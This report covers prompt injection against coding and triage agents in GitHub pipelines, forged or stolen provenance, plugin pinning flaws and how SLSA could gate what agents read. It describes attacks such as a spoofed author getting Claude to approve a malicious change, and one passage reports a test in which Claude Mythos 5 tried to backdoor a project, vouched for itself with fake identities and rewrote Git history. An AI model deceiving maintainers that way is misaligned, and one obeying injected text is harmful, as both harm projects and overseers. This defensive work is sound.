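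The calculation is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and an average hides large differences between targets. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, participants never broke Opus 4.5. A workflow resembling one of those would be much safer than the table suggests, and one resembling the other 13 would be less safe. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Outsiders usually know less, although they can read the workflow file and much of the prompt if the repository is public.

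If a project wants no more than a 1 percent chance of a break-in over 1,000 attempts, attacks can succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts, a rate roughly 200 times lower than Astra's internal result. Demonstrating that rate by the Wilson method would take about 384,000 attempts with no successes, which is more than the total made against all 13 models in the competition. No published rate is nearly that low, so for a run that can publish releases or reach a valuable secret, the project should restrict either what the agent reads or what it can do.

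For an agent that can only pick from a list of harmless labels, an attack success rate of a few percent would be acceptable, because someone would only occasionally have to correct a label. The tolerable rate depends on the agent's authority, so a project that has reduced that authority can let the agent read more.

A good score also may not apply to the agent a project runs. Triage often uses a cheaper model, and Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol still let through nearly 3 percent of indirect attacks in October. The agent's tools matter too. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers had a 78.6 percent chance of success by the 200th attempt when it operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

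Resistance can also fall from one release to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found regressions in its November models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help. Jailbreaks are a different threat from prompt injection, but these regressions are a reason to retest an agent whenever its model changes.

Some attacks work even if the model follows no malicious instruction. In GitInject's billing attack, an outsider submits a very long pull request description that gets the agent to write a very long answer. The attack succeeded against Opus 4.7, which had resisted every other attack the researchers tried on it. Each pull request cost the project up to $1.11, so even a hundred would be only a nuisance for most projects. Limiting the length of the input would reduce the cost, but of the defences tested, only the author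 filter prevented the attack.

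## When does a provenance record mislead?

The author filter worked in GitInject because GitHub recorded which account opened each pull request. In other cases, a provenance record can mislead an agent. Someone may have forged the record or stolen the account it names. The pipeline may never check the record against the content, or an agent or a hurried maintainer may pass the text along without recording its origin.

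### A name that anyone can type

GitHub authenticates the account that opens a pull request but not the author named in a commit, which is how TanStack's attacker could pose as "claude". In April 2026, Manifold Security showed that this gap could mislead an AI reviewer. According to SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, Manifold put a trusted developer's name and email address on a malicious change and submitted it to a review workflow that used Claude. The workflow's rules required automatic approval of requests from "recognized industry legends", and Claude approved the change.

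The rule was at least as much at fault as the model, because it made approval depend on a name that Claude could not verify. GitHub can also make a forged name more convincing, because it uses the same commit data to link commits to user profiles, as Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) explain. Some workflows similarly let a trusted bot such as Dependabot skip checks if its name appears as the account behind the run. An outsider may be able to spoof that condition, according to the documentation for zizmor, a tool that scans workflow files for security mistakes.

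The usual remedy for forged authorship is commit signing, which GitHub, OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation all recommend. A developer signs each commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A forger who types the developer's name still can't produce the developer's signature. After the attack on trivy-action, investigators could distinguish the malicious commits from the originals by their signatures, according to Ginesin's *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (2026).

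Signing would have stopped Manifold's change only if the workflow had required a signature from a listed key. A valid signature from an unknown key shouldn't count, since attackers can sign with their own keys. This check belongs outside the model, before the agent starts. Datadog, a monitoring company, requires both people and bots to sign their commits, and requires approval for every pull request.

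Commit signatures don't cover issues or comments, where most of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census appeared. For issues and comments, a pipeline has to rely on GitHub's record of the account that posted them.

A signed commit's hash is also a less reliable identifier than it seems. Ginesin showed that someone without the signing key can derive a second commit with the same content and a valid signature but a different hash. GitHub marks both as "Verified". The attacker can't use this to change the code, and a project that pins the full original hash still gets the original commit. But a tool that blocks a known malicious commit by its hash could miss the copy, so it should compare the content as well.

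### A genuine account in the wrong hands

Logins and signatures show that someone used the right credential, but that person may have stolen it. GitHub Next concedes that a hijacked maintainer's account keeps its "approved" rank. A hijacked bot on the trusted list does too. The firewall, the sandbox and safe outputs then have to limit the damage.

An attacker with stolen write access could give content an even higher rank. In early 2026 an attacker exploited a faulty workflow and obtained a token for the repository of Trivy, the vulnerability scanner that trivy-action runs. Pillar Security reports that the attacker bypassed branch protection and pushed two commits directly to the main branch. One added a document describing the attack, and the other defaced the README. If Trivy had used GitHub's integrity filter, both commits would have ranked as "merged", and even an agent with the strictest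 threshold could have read them.

The attacker also deleted 97 releases and published a malicious editor extension that tried to collect sensitive information through developers' own coding agents. The whole attack took less than 45 minutes, so a maintainer who checked the repository an hour after it began would have been too late to stop it.

The best protection is to require a second person's approval before a commit can reach the top rank. The filter could, for example, rank a commit as "merged" only if it came through a pull request approved by someone other than its author. A single stolen account then couldn't get a commit to that rank unless it could also turn off the requirement. Short-lived credentials also help. Datadog issues its GitHub credentials at run time, with only the permissions the job needs. Thieves are looking for long-lived credentials. In October 2026, Socket's *New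 GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) described a campaign that searched source code and its history for cloud and AI credentials.

Once a maintainer notices that their account was stolen, the pipeline has to stop trusting what the thief wrote. GitHub suggests adding compromised accounts to the filter's list of blocked users, but this also hides years of the maintainer's own work. A better rule would lower the rank of only what the account wrote after the suspected theft. CISA used a similar window when it told organisations which dates to check after the tj-actions compromise.

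Revoking a stolen signing key does not correct the provenance record. Ginesin notes that GitHub never re-evaluates a commit it has marked as "Verified". Commits signed by the thief therefore keep the mark. Honest commits keep it too, which is convenient after a routine key change, but after a theft the pipeline needs its own record of when it stopped trusting the key.

### A correct pin that the agents never checked

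In September 2026, researchers at the security firm AIR reported a flaw in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and the Gemini CLI. The flaw affects plugins, add-ons that an agent installs from a marketplace. A marketplace can pin a plugin to the hash of the commit that reviewers approved, to stop the plugin from changing after its review.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked whether they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different code without the user clicking anything, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. The trust boundary between the plugin's owner and the agent's user failed even though the review and the pin were both correct.

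An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, which is difficult to get but not rare. AIR's earlier research described the hijacking of 925 skills, another kind of add-on, through their repositories. About 134,000 agents were using those skills. AIR sells products that screen add-ons, so it benefits from making the danger sound serious, but two vendors did release fixes.

The fix is for the agent to compare the commit on disk with the pin after fetching a plugin, and stop if they don't match. According to Constantin's news report *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had patched their agents by September 21, Microsoft had not, and Google did not plan to because it was retiring the Gemini CLI. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem itself, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine.

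A plugin installer could also check the plugin's files against a separate hash, which would let it reject the wrong files even if it had mishandled the commit. Ginesin describes how the package manager Nix can store a commit's identifier together with a hash of the expected content.

AIR focuses on employees' computers, but a pipeline that installs plugins on a fresh machine for every run could also be exposed. Each machine would start without the malicious plugin from an earlier run, but the pipeline might install it again.

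Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code plug-in updates had no pinned version or content hash to check, so someone who reinstalled a plug-in received whatever was on its default branch at that moment. The plug-in then ran with all of the user's permissions and no sandbox.

### An outsider's words under a bot's name

Suppose an outsider reports a crash in a public repository and recommends a package to fix it. The maintainers don't know that the outsider controls the package. A triage agent with the threshold "none" reads the issue and posts a summary that repeats the recommendation. A coding agent with the threshold "approved" then looks for work.

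The table compares GitHub's published rules with the low-water-mark rule, under which the summary inherits the lowest level of its sources. It assumes that the triage agent posts as github-actions, which is on GitHub's list of recognised bots.

| Text | Level under GitHub's rules | If derived text inherits the lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's issue | None | None |
| The triage agent's summary | Approved | None, so the coding agent can't read it |
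| The coding agent's pull request, from a branch of the repository | Approved | The agent never writes it |
| The same pull request after a maintainer merges it | Merged | There is nothing to merge |

Under GitHub's rules, the recommendation rises from "none" to "approved" without anyone endorsing it. The maintainer who reviews the code sees a proposal from the project's own automation. A footer on the summary may link to the outsider's issue, but the published rules don't use that link to set the summary's level.

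Inheriting the lowest level has drawbacks, however. GitHub's maintenance guide describes the triage agent as a gate that code-changing agents depend on. If every summary ranked as "none", those agents could no longer read the triage agent's comments. A single comment from an outsider would also lower the level of a summary of a long discussion among maintainers.

Free text should still inherit the lowest level among its sources, because a reader can't tell which parts of a summary the outsider influenced. The pipeline could recover some of the lost usefulness by storing a list of sources with each summary, so that a stricter agent could skip the summary and fetch the trusted sources itself. The gateway already works out the level of each item it delivers, so it could pass the lowest one to the job that posts the comment. That job would also have to account for the level of any event text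 that entered through the prompt.

A label from a fixed list can be an exception, but only if none of the labels counts as an endorsement. GitHub Next makes "triaged" an approval label in one of its examples. A triage agent could easily apply that label just to record that it had finished, and the issue would then rank as "approved".

A provenance record can also hide where content came from when an agent runs on a developer's own computer. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes a pull request with 338 lines of code that Claude Code had written. The pull request's description disclosed this, but Git named kody-w as the author because the agent had inherited the developer's settings. If an agent read a stranger's web page and then posted a comment through a maintainer's account, GitHub would presumably treat the comment as the maintainer's own. Giving each agent its own account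 and signing key would distinguish its work from the developer's, but the account should not automatically be on the trusted list.

### How carefully do people endorse what an agent will read?

Users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, which gives some idea of how carefully maintainers might review text before endorsing it with a label or an emoji. The rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests may deserve approval, and it concerns what an agent may do rather than what it may read. Still, people who expect to say yes may find it hard to notice the rare request they should refuse.

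In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to put a backdoor into a real open-source project. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when someone challenged the change, the model used a fake identity to vouch for it and rewrote the Git history. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the maintainer did not accept the pull request and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This was not an ordinary deployment, because AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

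GitHub's filter would ignore a thumbs-up from a fake account, but fake accounts can still influence the maintainer whose reaction counts. A project could reduce this risk by requiring a second maintainer's endorsement before a powerful agent reads an outsider's text.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a hidden comment, as Kelly notes of the Copilot demonstration. GitHub could address this with an approval page that shows exactly what the agent will receive. It could then store a hash of that text with the approval and check that the hash still matches just before the agent reads the issue.

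## What does SLSA guarantee, and what did it miss in the TanStack attack?

SLSA ties a signed record of each build to the hash of the resulting package, much as a stored hash could tie an approval to one exact text. TanStack's malicious packages had such records, with genuine signatures.

The latest version of the SLSA specification is 1.2. A more recent copy has the same version number but adds a section on properties that don't fit the existing categories. VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide to the build tool Bazel, also treats 1.2 as current.

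The meaning of a SLSA level depends on the version. SLSA began with a single scale from 1 to 4 that covered both source code and builds. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, kept only the build requirements, and version 1.2 brought source code back as a separate track. "SLSA level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the track.

### The Build track

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for build provenance.

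| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes, such as a release built from a commit outside the official repository |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

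Level 1 helps with debugging, but anyone can forge the record. At level 2, forgery takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. Level 2 would have helped in the attack on Codecov, a code-testing service. The attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place users downloaded from, and provenance would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected build.

SLSA recommends level 3 for most releases, but reaching it usually requires significant changes to the build platform. SLSA makes a stolen publishing credential less useful only if somebody checks the provenance, since the thief can still upload a package but can't easily produce the right provenance for it.

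### The Source track

A perfectly isolated build of malicious code is still malicious, so SLSA's *Source* covers how each revision of the code came about.

| Source level | What it requires | Evidence for the consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | An identifier for each exact revision |
| 2 | A continuous history that nobody can rewrite | Who made each change, when, and which controls applied |
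| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the project's own rules on protected branches and tags | Which rules the platform enforced, such as passing tests |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted people to every change on a protected branch | Enforced review by two people |

Level 2 requires the hosting platform to attribute changes to authenticated accounts, so a made-up author name, like "claude" in the TanStack attack, would not count as evidence of who made a change. The platform must also prevent release tags from being moved, as they were in the tj-actions attack, although an attacker with administrator rights might be able to turn that protection off first.

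From level 3, a project has to show that its controls were continuous. If an administrator turns off a rule for an hour, the project can claim that rule again only from a new starting revision. At level 4, approval applies to the final version of a change, so a change edited after review has to be reviewed again. A project may permanently exempt a trusted bot such as Dependabot from the review requirement.

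SLSA states that the track doesn't address two maintainers who collude, malicious code that looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves without reading. Each hosting platform designs its own format for the detailed evidence, so most consumers will depend on a standard summary of it.

### What is in a provenance attestation?

An attestation for a build has a small number of fields, which SLSA defines.

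| Field | What it contains | How a consumer should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The package's name and digest, a hash of its contents | Recompute the digest and compare |
| `builder.id` | The platform that ran the build | Accept only known platforms |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters | Compare with the expected type |
| `externalParameters` | Inputs from outside the platform, such as the repository, branch and workflow | Treat as untrusted and compare with expected values |
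| `internalParameters` | The platform's own settings | No check needed |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Exact versions of what the build used, such as the source commit | Check where possible, but expect gaps |
| `metadata` | The run's identifier, start time and end time | Keep for investigations |

External parameters are "untrusted" because an attacker may have chosen them, even if the platform recorded them accurately. For example, someone could ask a trustworthy platform to build a project from a hostile fork, or to run a debugging workflow instead of the release workflow. The attestation would describe that build correctly, and the consumer would have to notice that it was the wrong build. Level 3 requires the list of external parameters to be complete.

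A branch name such as "main" points to different code over time, so the platform can record the exact commit under `resolvedDependencies`. But SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, even at level 3, so an attestation can omit one and still be valid.

The attestation doesn't normally list what a build takes from a cache. Under SLSA, the consumer is expected to rely on the platform named in `builder.id` to handle caches safely. SLSA recommends, but doesn't require, listing cached material as a dependency if it influences what the build is. The poisoned files in the TanStack attack came in through this gap.

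### How a consumer verifies it

Before checking any package, the consumer needs a list of the build platforms they trust, with the keys that may sign for each one and the highest level they trust it to. SLSA then recommends roughly these steps:

1. Verify the signature with a key on the list.
2. Compute the package's digest and compare it with the one in `subject`.
3. Confirm that the attestation uses the expected format.
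4. Look up the platform's level on the consumer's own list. A platform that isn't there gets level 1 at most.
5. Compare the platform, repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject parameters that the checker doesn't recognise.
6. Optionally, do the same for the package's dependencies.

The attestation has no field for the SLSA level. A cautious consumer may choose to trust a platform only to level 2, even if the platform advertises level 3.

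The expected values can come from several places. A consumer can accept the first version of a package and raise an alert when a later version's provenance differs, which is easy but assumes that the first version was sound. The project can publish the values itself, preferably with some protection against one person changing them alone. A language can also tie a package's name to its repository, as Go does. SLSA recommends that registries compare the provenance with the expected values when somebody uploads a package, since that protects every user at once.

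All of this assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but can't write to the project's repository. Someone with write access can change the source and the build instructions, and the expected values may still match.

A Verification Summary Attestation (VSA) saves consumers from repeating these checks. A verifier they trust checks a package and its attestations against a policy, then signs a short statement that lists the package's digest, the policy, whether the package passed, and the SLSA levels verified. A package's own level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, so the verifier can also list how many dependencies reached each level. A company can also use a VSA to show that its software passed without revealing its suppliers or an unannounced security fix.

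The consumer still has to check the verifier's signature, the digest, the result and the levels, and confirm that the summary is for the package they meant to download. If someone takes over the verifier, the summary does not protect the consumer.

### The isolation clauses at Build level 3

A level 3 platform has to guarantee the following, even between two builds of the same project:

- A build can't reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
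- Builds that run at the same time can't influence one another.
- A build can't affect the environment of a later build, so every build needs a fresh one.
- A build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output has to be identical with or without the cache.
- The platform can't open a service that lets somebody influence a build remotely, unless the provenance records every such interaction as an external parameter.

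SLSA suggests identifying each cache entry by everything that went into making it. In addition, either only the trusted part of the platform may write entries, or every entry needs its own level 3 provenance. That provenance would have shown that TanStack's cached files came from a stranger's pull request.

These clauses protect what SLSA calls a "well-intentioned build", but they don't stop a project from setting up its build in a risky way, such as by sending the work to a machine the platform doesn't control.

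### Were TanStack's attestations level 3?

Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity reported on the day of the attack that the malicious packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) repeated the claim two days later. SLSA's maintainers agree in their analysis that the attestations were valid but say that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2.

The malware presented the release job's OIDC token to Sigstore, the public signing service behind npm's provenance. Sigstore accepted the token because GitHub had issued it. The resulting attestations correctly named the platform, repository and workflow, since the malware had run in that workflow.

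The maintainers seem to be right about the level. In May 2023, three years before the attack, staff from Google and GitHub described npm's provenance as Build level 2 on SLSA's blog. Level 3 also requires that build steps can't access signing secrets, and the malware in the TanStack attack got the token from inside the build.

The table applies a consumer's checks to the malicious packages. The last row is an extra check that standard SLSA tools don't make.

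| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes |
| Does the digest match? | Yes |
| Is it the expected build platform? | Yes |
| Are the repository and workflow correct? | Yes |
| Does the platform reach Build level 3? | No, if the consumer follows the maintainers' rating |
| Did the workflow run succeed? | No |

A consumer who required SLSA level 3 would have rejected the malicious packages, but also every legitimate TanStack release with the same kind of provenance. The rule would have blocked the attack by excluding TanStack altogether.

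### Would level 3 have stopped the attack?

SLSA's maintainers say that a platform meeting the level 3 requirements would have blocked the cache poisoning. This is true almost by definition, because those requirements forbid a platform from letting one build poison another's cache. It's less clear which real platforms meet them.

GitHub's route to level 3 requires a project to call a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing its own. The maintainers acknowledge that this moves trust to whoever controls that workflow. SLSA has been announcing level 3 builders for GitHub Actions since 2022, and an example in the SLSA 1.2 specification rates one of them at level 3.

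However, *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) warned two years before the attack that attackers could use cache poisoning on GitHub to tamper with a level 3 build, and that the build would still produce signed provenance. If Khan was right, some builds labeled level 3 didn't satisfy the cache clause. The maintainers' distinction between levels 2 and 3 is a sound reading of the specification, but a project on GitHub couldn't safely assume that a level 3 builder prevented cache poisoning.

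GitHub's June 2026 cache restriction probably doesn't satisfy the clause either, because some runs can still write to the cache that a release build loads.

The maintainers also place the unsafe trigger, pull_request_target, outside SLSA's scope. That's reasonable for a specification about builds and source revisions, but TanStack's measuring workflow would still have run a stranger's code on a level 3 platform. If a project gave such a workflow valuable secrets, an attacker could steal them without touching a cache. Protection against that has to come from elsewhere, such as GitHub's new checkout defaults.

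An alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes something might also have caught the TanStack packages, without a level 3 platform. SLSA's maintainers think it would have worked within minutes. But it only works if the attacker makes the run fail, as the TanStack attacker did.

The other is an independent rebuild, where somebody else builds the package from the same source on separate machines. Those machines wouldn't have had the poisoned cache, so the rebuilt package would have been clean. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same output, comparing the two packages would also have exposed the malicious one. Somebody has to pay for the second build, and many projects' builds aren't reproducible.

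### Does provenance show anything beyond origin?

HeroDevs, which sells support for outdated software, wrote that signing had worked as designed in the TanStack attack, "and that's the problem". A later case supports the critics' argument better because no build went wrong in it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports on research by the security firm CloudSEK. On September 9, someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to release a malicious version of the npm package dforge-mcp. The malicious version was the latest for about 35 minutes. CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got in but suspects malware on a developer's machine.

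CloudSEK concluded that provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The attacker could push to the main branch, and the release workflow treated whatever was there as trusted. GitHub built the package, npm accepted it, and the attestation correctly identified the attacker's commit.

Here the build followed its instructions but the source was malicious, unlike in the TanStack attack, where attackers compromised the build of legitimate source code. The table compares what different safeguards would probably have done.

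| Safeguard | TanStack, May 2026 | dforge-mcp, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for valid provenance from the right repository | Nothing, the packages passed | Nothing, the package passed |
| Build level 3 isolation | Blocked the poisoned cache | Nothing, no other build interfered |
| Source level 4 review | Nothing, nobody had merged the malicious code | Stopped one account from changing the main branch alone |
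| Independent rebuild | Produced a clean package | Reproduced the malicious package |

The critics are right that valid provenance doesn't make a package trustworthy, and SLSA's maintainers largely agree. They say an attestation records what happened, and consumers have to use their own policy to judge whether that was good enough. The two sides disagree mostly about what people had come to expect from "level 3".

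Provenance is still useful. Even level 2 protects against dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes an impostor package under a name that a company's tools will fetch by mistake. The impostor can't have provenance from the real repository, so a consumer who checks for it will reject the package. Provenance also helps after an attack. CloudSEK could read the attacker's commit directly from Sigstore's public log.

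To protect against both attacks, a consumer would have to require strong evidence about the source as well as the build. Few small projects could supply that evidence, since Source level 4 needs two trusted people and many packages have a single maintainer. An alert on changes to the release workflow is more realistic for them. CloudSEK recommends watching the part of the workflow file that decides when the workflow starts. The attacker changed that part of dforge-mcp's workflow 14 minutes before enabling it to publish unattended.

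## Can SLSA be adapted to decide what an agent may read?

SLSA can be adapted only in part. Its methods suit the files that make up an agent, such as instructions and plugins, because others can check the process that produced them. Its formats are also useful for recording what an agent read. But SLSA has no way to grade a comment from a stranger, the kind of input that most needs grading.

A read gate checks the record of an issue's origin before an agent sees the issue, much as someone checks the record of a package's origin before installing it. The table pairs SLSA's main concepts with their closest counterparts for read gates.

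| SLSA concept | Counterpart for an agent's input | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact digest | A hash of the exact text the agent receives | Good |
| Builder identity | The platform's record of which account wrote the text | Partial: vouches for the record, not for the author |
| External parameters | The event that started the run | Partial: suits the event's type and account, not its text |
| Source track review | A maintainer's endorsement | Good, and stricter than a label |
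| Build level 3 isolation | A separated agent run | Partial: keeps runs apart but allows any input the run requests |
| Verification summary | The read gate's verdict | Good, if the gate decides before the agent reads |

### Hashes, endorsements and verdicts

SLSA defines an artifact as any fixed block of data and allows uses beyond software, so a GitHub comment qualifies. The comment's web address stays the same when its author edits it, so only a hash can tie a record to one version. The gate has to hash the text the model will receive, including any hidden HTML comments.

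The Source track's review rules would make endorsements stronger. They require approval of the final version and limit each approval to one context, such as one branch of one repository. If colleagues approve a change in somebody's fork, the original project still has to review it. Under the same rule, endorsing an issue for a triage agent wouldn't endorse it for an agent that writes code. Maintainers could approximate this on GitHub by giving each workflow its own approval label.

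Reviewers must also be able to see what they are approving. SLSA gives the example of an image containing a malicious message that a reviewer can't read because the review page shows only the file's raw data. Hidden comments in an issue cause the opposite problem, since a reviewer can see them only in the raw text.

One of SLSA's optional controls has the platform keep the comments on a code change and prevent anyone from editing them once the project has accepted the change. This would stop some of the late edits that RyotaK exploited, but it wouldn't cover an open issue. SLSA suggests the control for education, investigations and audits, not for ranking what people wrote.

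A verification summary is a good way to record the gate's verdict because it names the policy that the verifier applied. The same issue can pass for a triage agent and fail for a coding agent, and two summaries could record both results. However, unlike a package's contents, an issue's standing can change after it passes. A maintainer may add a refusal label an hour later, or discover that the author's account had been stolen. The gate should therefore check the issue again at each read, or let its verdicts expire quickly.

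### Instruction files, plugins and tool definitions

Instruction files and merged code belong to source revisions, for which the hosting platform can issue verification summaries. SLSA assigns Source level 0 to any revision without a summary, and the platform need not make claims about revisions on unprotected branches. A pipeline could load CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md only from a revision whose summary names the main branch. An outsider's pull request would have no such summary, so this rule would have kept out the instruction files that misled most of the models in GitInject.

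A project can add its own properties to the source summary, with names that begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. One such property could mean that two maintainers had reviewed a file as instructions for an agent. The platform would have to enforce that review before it issued the summary. This needs no new SLSA track, but it needs a platform that issues source summaries. The specification's GitHub example points to a proof of concept. Loading instruction files from the default branch gives much of the same protection today, but without the signed evidence.

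Projects that relax their review rules for documentation can let malicious instructions reach an agent. SLSA describes a project that exempts Markdown files from two-person review and then receives a malicious program disguised as `help.md`. An attacker targeting an agent doesn't need a disguised program, because the agent can follow ordinary sentences in a Markdown file. Any exemption for documentation should exclude instruction files.

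Plugins also have producers and versions, so a pipeline can pin them to a hash. The pin works only if the pipeline checks the files it receives against that hash, and the agents in the Plugin4Shell case skipped this check.

A tool definition describes what a tool does and how to call it. A pipeline could save the definition's hash the first time it uses a tool and stop if the definition later changes. This detects changes but doesn't show that the first version was accurate. VentureBeat's *AI tool poisoning exposes a major flaw in enterprise agent security* points out that no person checks whether these descriptions are true. Its author had reported the problem to CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, where a maintainer split the report into one part on deception when the agent chooses a tool, such as impersonation, and another on tools that behave differently from their descriptions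 when they run. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, its behaviour can change while its definition and hash stay the same.

### A comment has no production process to grade

SLSA levels grade the steps that produced a package, and a comment has no such steps. SLSA treats anything a person wrote directly as the start of the supply chain and does not trace its provenance further back. An attestation for a comment could only show which account posted which text and when, which GitHub already records.

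One of SLSA's guiding principles is to "trust code, not individuals", because code stays fixed and people can analyse it, while individuals make mistakes and lose their credentials. A read gate can't follow this principle for a new comment, because it can only use the author's standing until someone endorses the text. GitHub's integrity levels therefore rank people, unlike SLSA's levels.

In SLSA's terms, the stranger who wrote the comment is its producer. According to SLSA, its controls can't directly stop a producer who intends to harm consumers, so consumers need some other basis for trust. For a package, that might be an active user community or the company's reputation, but a first-time commenter has neither.

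SLSA's approach to identity does carry over. It accepts pseudonyms because an account's history often matters more in open-source projects than its owner's legal name. A read gate likewise needs an authenticated account and its history, so outsiders could report bugs without proving their legal identity.

The text itself is harder to check. A gate can compare the repository, the event type and the account that triggered it with expected values, as a consumer does with a build's external parameters. It has no expected value for the text, since every new issue has different text. SLSA lets a checker accept any value for a parameter if every possible value is known to be safe. An issue's title may meet that condition when a script handles it as data, but not when an agent reads it, because the possible values include every possible prompt injection.

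A provenance record also can't show how a text will affect the model that reads it. In GitInject, the same malicious instruction file misled Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, even though the file's origin was identical in both cases.

### The agent chooses its inputs as it runs

Even at Build level 3, SLSA requires a build's record to list every external parameter but not every dependency the build fetches. This distinction works badly for agents. If a workflow pastes an issue's text into the prompt, the text is an external parameter and must be recorded. If the workflow supplies only the issue's number and the agent fetches the text, the text is a dependency and the platform may omit it. The second route is safer because a gate can check the text before the agent reads it, but SLSA allows its record to be less complete. A version of SLSA for agents would have to require a complete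 list of everything fetched.

The isolation rules have a similar weakness. SLSA requires level 3 builds to be free of outside influence, except what the build itself requested. In an ordinary build, those requests come from a script that maintainers wrote. An agent decides what to request partly based on what it has just read, so a stranger's issue can send it to a hostile web page. Because the request comes from within the run, it breaks no isolation rule. The ban on cache poisoning would still help, and would have protected Cline's release workflow.

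The pipeline can avoid this problem by choosing the inputs before the agent starts. An early draft of SLSA required "hermetic" builds, which use nothing outside a fixed list of inputs, and the maintainers may bring the idea back in a future Build level 4. In a hermetic agent run, a script would collect the texts, the gate would filter them, and the agent would work without web access or tools for fetching more. This suits release notes, where the list of changes is known in advance, but not debugging, where the agent often has to read one file to find out which one it needs next.

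A build platform signs its provenance after the build has finished, when the consumer can still refuse the package. By the time anybody receives a similar record of an agent's run, the agent may already have leaked a key or posted a comment. The gate therefore has to check each item before the agent reads it. The TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, points out that the same prompt may produce a different answer, so a second run can't confirm the first the way an independent rebuild might confirm a package.

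### What an agent writes should inherit its sources' level

SLSA rates a package separately from its dependencies so that projects can start improving without first securing everything they rely on. If a check on what an agent may read rated text separately from its sources, it would let untrusted text pass as trusted. GitHub's rules already do this with a bot's summary of a stranger's issue.

A SLSA verification summary can record how many dependencies are at each level. A gate could count an agent's sources by integrity level in the same way, then apply the low-water-mark rule to what the agent writes. SLSA also distinguishes an empty count, which means there were no dependencies, from a missing one, which means the verifier makes no claim. A gate should treat a missing count as integrity level "none".

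SLSA's review exemption for trusted robots would need a similar change. The exemption covers automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. An agent can meet this definition and still act differently because of an issue it has read. For accounts that an attacker might influence, SLSA mentions two common remedies: barring bots from contributing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviews when a bot is involved. Both would be sensible for agents that read outsiders' text.

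### A read record for release notes

Suppose an agent drafts the release notes for a public project. The notes will appear under the project's name, so the maintainers set the gate's threshold at "approved". The table shows an invented record of one run, with hashes shortened to four characters. In this project, merging a pull request endorses its code and description as they stood at the merge.

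| Item | Digest | Author | Endorser and digest endorsed | Integrity level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md on the main branch | 3f9a | Ana, maintainer | Ben, 3f9a | Merged | Admit |
| Code in pull request 418 | b71c | Kit, outsider | Ana, b71c | Merged | Admit |
| Description of pull request 418 | e05d | Kit, outsider | Ana, 94a2 | None | Withhold |
| Message of an early commit in pull request 418 | 1d6e | Kit, outsider | Nobody | None | Withhold |
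| Issue 402 | 6c18 | Lee, outsider | Ben, 6c18 | Approved | Admit |
| Comment on issue 402 | a930 | Sam, outsider | Nobody | None | Withhold |
| Triage agent's summary of issue 402 and its comment | d42f | Project's bot | Nobody | None | Withhold |

The gate first applies any rules about blocked users and refusal labels. For each remaining item, it then takes these steps, where m is the threshold:

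1. Compute h, the hash of the text exactly as the agent would receive it.
2. Find the starting level b. For a person's text, this is the author's rank. For an agent's text, it is the lowest level among the sources.
3. If a trusted person has endorsed h at level e for this agent, set L = max(b, e). Otherwise, set L = b.
4. Add the item to the record, then admit it only if L ≥ m.

If the gate can't establish the author or the sources, it sets b to "none". It writes each row before delivering the text, so the record also shows what the agent requested but never received.

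Kit's description fails because Kit edited it after Ana merged the pull request, so the text no longer matches the digest that Ana endorsed. GitHub's published rules would still rank it as "merged". If Kit only corrected a spelling mistake, the agent loses a useful description until a maintainer endorses the new version.

The commit message fails for a different reason. SLSA notes that reviewers often look only at the combined effect of a pull request, but an ordinary merge also brings the branch's earlier commits into the main branch. An agent that writes release notes is likely to read those commits' messages, which perhaps nobody has reviewed. SLSA's remedy is to combine the approved changes into a single new commit, which keeps the earlier ones out of the main branch's history.

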